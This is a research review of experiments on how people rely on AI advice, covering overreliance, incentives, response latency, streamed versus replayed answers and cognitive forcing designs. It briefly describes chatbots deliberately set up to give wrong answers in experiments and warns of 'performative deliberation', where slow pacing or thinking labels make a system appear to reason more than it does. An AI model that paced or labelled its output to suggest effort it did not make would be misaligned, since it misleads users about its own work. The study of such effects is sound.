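In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes in the first experiment to test the idea that people weigh costs and benefits when they decide whether to check an AI. Several earlier experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI advice just as often when it came with an explanation, and some researchers blamed fixed biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggested that the explanations had not saved people any work. In one of the earlier experiments, for example, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient, but checking that list is about as hard as guessing the total.

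In their own five experiments, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path to the exit, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. This made it possible to vary the terms of the checking rule one or two at a time:

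| Change | Term in the rule | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of a small one, no explanation | c rises | Rose |
| Highlighted path added, small or medium maze | c falls a little | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added, large maze | c falls a lot | Fell |
| Path written out instead of highlighted, medium or large maze | c rises | Rose |
| Path turns blue once it has crossed a wall, large maze | c falls, q rises | Fell to zero |
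| $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct answer, large maze | L rises | Fell |

Nearly all of these results fit the rule, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in the medium maze too, and it did not clearly do so. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so the zero is a rough figure. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

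The researchers conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable part of how people think. The blue path is weak evidence for this, because people can notice a blue line on the wrong side of a wall without deciding to check. The bonus is much better evidence, because people caught more errors even though it changed nothing on the screen.

Participants also responded to things other than money. The AI was wrong on roughly one maze in five, so a perfect check was worth about 10 cents at the higher bonus, or half a minute of a participant's time at the experiments' usual rate of pay. At the lower bonus, it was worth about half a second of their time. The first three experiments paid no bonus, yet people still rejected wrong suggestions when the error was easy to see. The loss in the rule must therefore include things like the wish to be right, or the fun of solving a maze,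 which a few participants mentioned.

It is less clear how far the result applies to chatbots. In the mazes, the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with a smooth explanation that has no visible flaw, and then reading the explanation may take time without raising q.

### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

People can also avoid acting on bad advice by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Only some could get an answer from a language model, but everyone could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

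The researchers picked details that few online texts mention so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up, and it almost always did. This was a sensible choice because people who use an AI that is usually right *should* say "I don't know" less often, so a drop would not reveal much about their judgment.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%.

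The other three experiments added financial stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence after each question. The fourth dropped the ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the stakes at every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

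| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Third experiment (on request) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth (on request, reminders) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (automatic, reminders) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Third experiment | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

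When no money was at stake, the AI's wrong answers reduced the share of correct answers from about 28% to around a third of that. The share would have stayed at about 28% if the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, so people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. Yet their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 among people who had no AI and no money at stake.

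With the payments, answering is worthwhile only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and, since they declined only 8%, 76% wrong. That comes to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents. (They were guessing too much as well, because declining every question would have cost nothing.)

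Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the increase would be smaller for people who had AI. They did not find this difference. In the fourth experiment, money raised the rate by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, and the gap between the two groups barely changed. Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. With money, they requested its answer for an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they answered more questions correctly.

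These findings support only limited conclusions because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, and participants did not know this. If participants believed from experience that a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, they would expect to earn 8 cents a question by adopting its answer and nothing by saying "I don't know", so a sensible person would almost never decline to answer. The drop shows that people failed to recognise an unusual kind of question on which this AI was poor, not that they rely on AI too much in general. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the drop is as large when the advice is usually right. The three newer models that the researchers tried answered most of the six questions correctly, but all three got the car in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong.

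### An AI that is right about half the time

Testing whether people can tell good advice from bad requires giving them both. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

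In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3, and their confidence was not noticeably lower if they got more wrong answers from it.

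Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". People followed the chatbot's right answers only 13 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, which is certainly poor calibration. But the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of anyway. Some of those who followed the chatbot to 10 cents would have given that answer without it, so the chatbot failed to correct their mistake rather than causing it. That may also be why access to such an unreliable chatbot did so little harm overall. If half of its answers were right, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it.

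The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 74.6% among people with unlimited time, although one would expect a time limit to raise that share by making checking harder. The time limit did reduce the number of puzzles they solved, with or without the chatbot.

The third experiment involved 450 people online. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. They were therefore better than the control group at judging when to trust the chatbot, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

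### Why money helps more in some tasks

Money at stake raises L, so it should lead to more checking wherever checking is possible. It helped in all three sets of experiments, but by different amounts. In the film experiments, people with AI answered 5 to 7 percentage points more questions correctly when money was at stake. In the puzzle experiment, the gain was almost 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong.

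The feedback may account for much of the difference. A person who has just lost a reward by following the chatbot learns that p is higher than they thought, whereas participants in the film experiments never found out which answers were right. Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Another likely reason is that q was higher for the puzzles. Anyone can check that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together, but they cannot work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have not seen. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64.2% were right with rewards and feedback and 42.4% without, so some of the improvement came from people trying harder at the puzzles themselves.

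An earlier experiment found a less consistent effect of stakes. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 85 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Some expected a fixed payment, and others a bonus that shrank with every mistake. People who stood to lose 80 cents per mistake switched to the AI's answer more often than people on fixed pay when it was right, and were no worse at resisting it when it was wrong. People who stood to lose only 10 cents were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay. But the differences were tiny, and final accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% without, about the same as guessing. Raising L gives people a reason to check the AI's advice, but they can't do so if they can hardly tell a fake review from a genuine one.

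A trial at Clemson University should give a better idea of how stakes affect reliance on an AI that is mostly right. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026) in August, with 400 planned participants, and the register lists no results yet. Participants count objects in images with help from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. They earn 25 cents for a correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one, depending on their group. Even at the highest penalty, someone who always follows the AI earns about 4 cents per image on average. This avoids the main problem with the film questions, where any reliance on the AI was a mistake. The researchers will also measure how much people would pay to have the AI.

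### Access cost itself

None of these experiments randomly made the same AI easier or harder to reach, which is the change that free and instant advice brings about. They varied other things:

| | What varied | Cost of getting AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Maze size, explanations, reward | Always zero, as the suggestion was on the screen |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | AI or no AI, money | On request or automatic, but only between experiments |
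| Shaw and Nave | AI or no AI, right or wrong answers, time limit, rewards with feedback | The same for everyone who had the AI |
| Yu and colleagues | Required use of AI or none, task difficulty | The same for everyone who had the AI |
| Cheng and colleagues (donated messages) | Nothing, as they observed ordinary use | Not measured |

When a study compares people with and without AI, one group can get the AI's advice for almost no money or effort, and the other can't get it at all. The comparison measures the total effect of having the AI, but not whether people would rely on it differently if it took ten minutes to reach or cost a dollar.

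The closest thing to a test of instant access is a comparison of Marcoccia and colleagues' last two experiments. People had to request the AI's answer in one and saw it automatically in the other. With no money at stake, they said "I don't know" to 2% of the questions when they had to ask and 1% when they did not. With money at stake, the figures were 8% and 7%. They got slightly fewer questions right when the answer appeared automatically (7% against 11% without money, and 14% against 16% with it). The experiments used different participants, so even these small differences may not be due to the change in access. There was also little room for an effect, because asking took only one click and, with no money at stake, people who had to ask did so for more than five of the six questions.

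## What a slow answer or visible effort does to trust

Once someone has asked for advice, they still have to wait for it. This latency, the time between a request and the start or end of the answer, can be a fraction of a second for a stored reply and a minute or more for a model that works through a problem first. A wait could affect reliance in two ways. People may treat it as evidence about the answer, for example that the adviser has worked hard or that the software is struggling. They may also use the time to think about the question themselves. (The YouTube experiment found no sign of a third possibility, that people value something more because of the time they have sunk into it.)

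The two effects change calibration differently. The invented person from earlier accepts 72 of an AI's 80 right answers and 16 of its 20 wrong ones, which gives 76 correct decisions. If a slow display makes the AI look more careful, and this person now accepts half of the advice they used to reject, they will accept 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Their correct decisions rise to 78 because the AI is usually right, but they also accept more errors and are no better at spotting them. If they instead use the wait to work out their own answer, they may reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

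A change in what people believe about slow answers could improve calibration only if they were more (or less) accurate than fast ones. Otherwise, it makes people rely more on both right and wrong advice, or less on both, whereas useful thinking makes them rely more on right advice relative to wrong advice.

### The labor illusion

The best-known experiments on visible effort are about websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for the same flight on a simulated travel site. Some got results immediately, and others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, half saw only a progress bar, and the other half also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices. People who had watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw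 only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups, so the higher ratings came from the display.

In the second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites that gave identical results, one instantly and one after a wait. When the slow site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

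Buell and Norton explain this as an illusion of labour. When people see a display of work, the service seems to be trying harder, so they feel grateful and value it more. They also tested whether people value the service more only because the display tells them the site has searched widely. In the third experiment, some participants read a list of about 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. On average, they guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search guessed 28. Yet those who read the list valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13).

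The amount of work the service actually did seemed to matter little. In the fourth experiment, it searched either 3 sites or 36, and the number made no significant difference to how people valued it. But showing the work raised ratings by 0.21 points with 3 sites and 0.69 with 36, and only the larger increase was significant on its own. With 116 participants, the experiment was too small to rule out that showing the work has a larger effect when there is more of it to show.

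The effect reversed when the result was bad. On a simulated dating site, people matched with someone whose photograph was unattractive rated the service at 2.47 if they had watched a 15-second search and 3.24 if the match appeared instantly. So visible effort does not make people overlook a failure they can see. This is only slightly reassuring about AI advice, because people know at once whether they like a photograph, but a bad investment tip can look just like a good one.

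These ratings measure trust more than reliance. They combine answers about quality, willingness to use and pay for the service, and whether other people would approve of it. Visibility can also improve the work itself when human staff do it, though a language model does not work any better because a user is watching the text appear. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017) let customers and food service workers see each other. Customers reported 22.2% higher quality, and orders took 19.2% less time.

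### Why two studies of slow algorithms disagree

A slow answer with no visible effort can make an algorithm look worse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first few, participants imagined predicting students' success or a product's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They were told that some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause", or similar phrases. In the third study, they rated the colleague's slow predictions as much more accurate than the fast ones (4.85 against 3.34 out of 7), but the algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate (4.69 against 4.91).

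People took slowness as a sign of effort from both the colleague and the algorithm, but 81% thought that predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. The more effort people thought the colleague had made, the more accurate they thought the colleague's predictions were. For the algorithm, perceived effort had no relationship with perceived accuracy. Efendić and colleagues then varied the difficulty by changing how much information the adviser had. When the adviser had one or two pieces of information, slow predictions seemed more accurate than fast ones. When the adviser had nine or ten, slow predictions seemed less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other.

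The last study tested reliance with real money. Two hundred people saw an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches, each with a stated response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three forecasts and earned 5p for each one that came true. Of the 600 choices, 63.5% were fast forecasts. The response times were assigned at random and were unrelated to accuracy, so choosing fast forecasts didn't reduce people's earnings on average. But people may have relied on speed instead of judging the matches. Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose fast forecasts more often than Britons did (67.6% against 59.3%).

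Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion about slowness. Their participants made simple visual judgments with help from an algorithm that was either good or bad. Some used a fast version and others a slow one. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park's 2020 thesis on the same research, reports that people using the slow version followed the good algorithm more, and the bad one somewhat less, than people using the fast version. In interviews, people said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their way of estimating with the algorithm's.

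The results probably conflict mainly because Efendić and colleagues told people about a delay, whereas Park and colleagues made them wait. Reading about a delay can change what people believe, but it gives them no extra time to think. The tasks also differed. People can form their own view of a picture, but the participants who had to predict a student's success had no details about the student, so extra time would hardly have helped them.

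The two studies also measured different things. Efendić and colleagues found that people relied less on a slow algorithm, but they didn't compare good advice with bad, so they couldn't tell whether people relied on it more wisely. Park and colleagues did make that comparison. In their study, a wait increased reliance on the good algorithm and reduced it on the bad one, as we would expect if people used the time to think. The increase was larger than the reduction, which might mean that the wait also made both algorithms look a little better, but this is a guess.

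Another difference is that most of the participants in the earlier studies by Efendić and colleagues saw fast and slow predictions side by side, which makes speed hard to ignore. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one study 236 people saw either only fast or only slow football forecasts, and those who saw slow ones still rated them lower. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the twelfth. People who use a slow algorithm every day may therefore become less impressed by it, even if the waiting gives them time to think. (Designers can also impose a wait for that purpose, as a form of cognitive forcing.)

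### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

People ask chatbots, unlike forecasting algorithms, to write, criticise and advise, which may look more like work that deserves thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether people judge a chatbot's answers differently when they take longer to start. They randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer from GPT-4o. After that, the text always appeared at the same speed. Half the participants did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the other half did three advice tasks, such as advising a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

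People sent prompts, copied, pasted and restarted conversations about equally often whether they waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an answer. But they rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also rated them as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), while usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ clearly from either. Ratings of trust in the information did not differ between the groups.

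The differences are small, and almost everyone gave high marks. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people after random assignment because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended, which may have made the groups less comparable. Still, the results fit the idea that some people interpret a pause as thought. Of the 140 participants who said they noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

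Only five of the 140 mentioned using the time productively, such as by planning their next question or rereading the instructions, and all five had waited 9 seconds. So a wait does not automatically make people think. People in the visual tasks may have thought during the wait because they had their own estimate to consider. We can't tell whether the waits affected calibration here, because the tasks had no right answers.

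### The same answer, streamed or all at once

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. An operator can also store an answer and reuse it when someone else asks the same question, which saves computing and can make the whole text appear at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how this affects people's opinion of an answer on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors ask two anonymous models a question, see both answers side by side, and can vote for one or call them equal before learning which models wrote them.

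From March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same opening question, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The software was supposed to release stored answers in small pieces to make them look new, but a fault shortened the pauses between pieces. A typical replay took 0.3 seconds, and a typical new answer took 4.3 seconds.

The random draw matters because fast and slow answers normally differ in other ways. Long answers take longer to write, hard questions get long answers, and some of the strongest models are slow. When the same model got the same question, only chance decided whether the visitor saw a stream or a replay, so a consistent difference in votes must be due to the replay. Chen and colleagues checked that visitors' experience and the time of day did not differ between the two. The replayed answers were about 1% longer, but this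 should have slightly helped them because longer answers tend to win on the site.

Replayed answers won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replayed answer and a new one. The main estimate, which compares answers to the same question, is that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

A second comparison used 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. This comparison was not itself randomized, because a text had to appear as a new answer before the site could replay it. The visitors and rival answers also differed. Still, it shows that worse texts were not the reason the replays lost.

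Voters could add labels to explain their choice, and they used them to criticise the content of the replayed answers:

| Label | Replay compared with new answer | Same text, replayed compared with streamed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 points | −23.2 points |
| Superficial | +12.7 points | +12.2 points |
| Incorrect | +8.0 points | +7.0 points |

The last row is the most relevant to calibration. How a text appears does not affect its accuracy, so voters who called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once were not responding to its accuracy. They may have picked the label to justify a choice they had already made, so Chen and colleagues do not treat their use of it as proof that people believed particular claims less.

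Part of the penalty for instant text came from the contrast with an answer still being written next to it. When both answers were replays, each got a thumbs-up 1.4 percentage points less often than when both were new, from a base of 5.6%, so instant text did worse even without that contrast. The drop was 3.0 points for a replay next to a new answer.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think that less work went into an instant answer, as in the labor illusion, or they may find text easier to follow when it unfolds. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations. The setting also limits how far the result applies. Only repeated questions could trigger a replay, and the ten most common made up 62% of the cases. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and schools and universities use the site a lot. Voting for one of two answers also differs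 from deciding whether to act on a single piece of advice.

Even so, people preferred the version that seemed to take some work, although both versions took the same computation to produce. This result counts against the simple view that people trust instant AI answers because of their speed.

### Slow days and unasked questions

The random draw can't show whether people prefer a slow stream to a fast one, so Chen and colleagues used delays caused by heavy demand. When a model's provider gets too many requests, everyone using the model waits longer, whatever they ask. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, the researchers measured how slow each answer was for its model and length. They then predicted that slowness from how slow the same model was for *other* visitors that day, relative to other models.

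This method isolates the effect of waiting only if congestion is unrelated to who visits or what they ask, and affects their behaviour only through the wait. The first condition looks plausible, since visitors on congested days did not ask longer questions and were not more experienced. The second is less certain, because models produced less reasoning text on congested days, which may have changed the answers a little, and an overloaded server could also slow the rest of the site. The evidence from congestion is therefore weaker than the evidence from the draw.

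Answers that streamed more slowly did not win more votes. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so people may have penalised slow answers somewhat but did not give them much extra credit. This does not contradict the higher ratings that Tan and colleagues found, because they delayed only the first word, whereas congestion lengthened the total time until the last word.

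Waiting did make people less likely to ask another question. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion alone was similar but less precise. Moderate waits made almost no difference, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share with a second question was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. This may be why waits of up to 20 seconds did not reduce the number of prompts in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, whose participants also had tasks to finish.

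Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered free ChatGPT access between 2023 and 2025. WildChat has no votes, but it records whether users sent another message, which they did after 39.2% of 4,378,514 replies. That rate fell by about 1.3 percentage points when a reply took nearly three times as long. The estimate based on congestion, which compared models used in the same hour, showed a drop of 1.8 points. The effect was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the congestion estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was any effect.

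A vote between two answers does not show whether a delay discouraged follow-up questions, because a delay that affects both answers leaves the winner unchanged. It's also unclear how much losing those questions matters. An unasked follow-up could have been a useful check, such as asking where a figure came from, or a minor question that hardly needed asking. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether people already had what they wanted or whether the answers were correct.

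### Thinking time as a cost signal

Many chatbots now offer a "thinking" mode, in which the model spends longer before it answers. Some show a label or a summary of the reasoning while the user waits. This display suggests how much computation the answer took. It can help users judge an answer only if the time shown reflects real computation, and if answers that take more computation are more (or less) likely to be right.

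Response time often reflects something other than how much reasoning went into an answer, and users have no easy way to check. Congestion slows an answer without adding any reasoning, and a stored answer appears instantly however much computation it originally took. Designers can also set the pace. Buell and Norton adjusted their animation so that everyone saw the same number of sites searched, whether the wait lasted 10 seconds or 60. Tan and colleagues left out "thinking" labels to isolate the effect of time, but they mention research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust. They also warn of "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing makes a system appear to reason more than it does.

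Even an honest timer is hard to interpret, because extra computation tends to go to hard questions. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Questions | Thinking time | Right answers | Right answers if limited to 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 5 seconds | 57 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Hard | 40 | 60 seconds | 28 (70%) | 20 (50%) |

The extra time adds eight right answers, yet an answer that took a minute is much more likely to be wrong than one that took five seconds. A user who trusts slow answers more will therefore rely most on the answers that most need checking. Choosing the slower mode makes sense for a given hard question, but when comparing answers to different questions, a long thinking time should be a warning. People may well take it as a good sign instead, since participants in the study that varied difficulty thought slow predictions were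 more accurate when the task was hard.

Among these experiments, only Park and colleagues found evidence that a delay can help people tell good advice from bad. The benefit seems to have come from the time to think, not from anything the delay revealed about the algorithm. The other experiments could not show such a benefit because Buell and Norton held the flight results constant, Efendić and colleagues used delays unrelated to accuracy, and neither Tan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured whether answers were right.

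Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill part of this gap. Readers would see the same answer either unfold at a readable pace or appear mostly in a final burst, and half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model has done. If this weakened the preference for unfolding text, it would suggest that people had been giving the AI credit for effort. Readers would also estimate how likely a specific claim is to be correct before giving any overall opinion, and the researchers would know whether it is.

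## Requiring a judgment before the AI's advice is accepted

A wait gives people time to think about a question, but they can spend that time on something else. Cognitive forcing makes thinking harder to avoid by requiring them to do some of the work before the AI's advice appears or before they can accept it.

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors happen because doctors know enough but put the facts together badly. Medical schools can teach students about common biases in advance. Hospitals can also intervene at the moment of decision, with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. In 2003, Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried the idea on AI interfaces in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They cite medical studies in which intervening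 at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that most people rely on a general opinion of how good the AI is, because judging each suggestion on its merits takes effort. An explanation may then just make the AI look more competent, and a better explanation won't help if nobody reads it closely.

### What a first answer adds

Suppose a person who would get 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone has an AI adviser that is right on 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the person answers first, they can sort the AI's suggestions into two groups:

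| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person agrees with the AI | 56 | 6 | 10% |
| Person disagrees with the AI | 24 | 14 | 37% |

People who answer first can concentrate on the 38 cases where they disagree with the AI, which contain 14 of its 20 errors. Otherwise, they know only that any suggestion has a 20% chance of being wrong. Answering first also makes checking easier, because they have already done much of the work. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise interpret cognitive forcing as a change in the effort a decision takes.

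Disagreement alone is not a reason to reject the advice. The AI is still right in 24 of those 38 cases, and someone who always kept their own answer would score 70, while someone who always took the AI's would score 80.

The benefit disappears if the person knows nothing about the subject. Someone who guesses will disagree with 50 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, the same 20% as before. The benefit also shrinks if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because the person then agrees with more of the wrong suggestions and sees no reason to check them.

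Answering first may also protect people from anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of the tools clinicians use to sort patients by risk, warns that a "high risk" rating can add unjustified weight to a decision about restricting someone's liberty. A clinician who has already written down a judgment starts from that instead of from the rating. But people can also cling to their own first answer, as Ronayne and Sgroi's participants seem to have done when they had put effort into it.

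Two measures that Raees and Papangelis describe can separate useful thinking from stubbornness: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who is merely stubborn will rarely be misled, but will also rarely switch to right advice.

### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both the ingredient and its replacement from lists of about ten options, so someone picking at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and make the best complete swap about 1%.

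A simulated AI listed the ingredients in the photograph and suggested four replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. It picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it left that ingredient off its list and suggested removing the next-best choice, which contained few carbohydrates. A careful participant could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the rice was missing.

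The researchers compared six designs. One had no AI. Two showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also said how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The other three were forcing designs. In "on demand", people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In "update", they made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In "wait", they spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. (Some people also tried one of three exploratory designs, which the paper does not report.)

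| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient removed** | | | |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| **Best complete swap** | | | |
| All meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI right (calculated) | 17% | 46% | 41% |

(The calculated rows follow from the other two, because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals. They are approximate.)

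When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with plain explanations. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people with plain explanations. Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. The AI's bad advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them.

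Buçinca and colleagues also predicted that forcing would improve overall accuracy, but it did not. The calculated rows suggest why, since a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals adds slightly less than 5 points overall, and a loss of 5 points on the other three-quarters cancels most of that. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe these forcing designs as having reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. In all the groups with AI, people would have found the right ingredient more often by always accepting the AI's choice.

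Let p again be the chance that the AI is wrong. On these figures, forcing helps people find the right ingredient only if

0.19 × p > 0.05 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 21%. For the complete swap, the threshold is about 44%. Neither number is precise, since the loss on right advice is small enough to be chance, but the AI's actual error rate of 25% was close to the first threshold and well below the second. The same forcing design could therefore help with a poor AI and do harm with a good one.

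The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than clicking a button or waiting. Only the "update" design required people to make a judgment and recorded their first answer. For the other designs, the experiment can't show how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, or from a correct answer to wrong advice.

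### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings (out of 5) are less dramatic:

| | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 |
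| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. The claim about a trade-off is based mostly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less.

Such a correlation could arise even if nobody minded the forcing. Someone who notices that the AI has missed the rice has good reason to trust it less, while someone who follows its advice to the wrong ingredient doesn't know it made a mistake. The low ratings may therefore partly reflect the AI's mistakes, which the more careful participants were better able to notice.

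### Psychiatric risk, writing plans and manipulative chatbots

In the nutrition task, the evidence of a mistake was in the photograph. Psychiatric decisions are harder to check, and an earlier paper on AI tools in depression care, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, noted that nobody had explored what forcing would do there. Vejandla and colleagues have since tested it with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. As Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise the results, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. (Need for cognition is a personality trait, roughly how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.)

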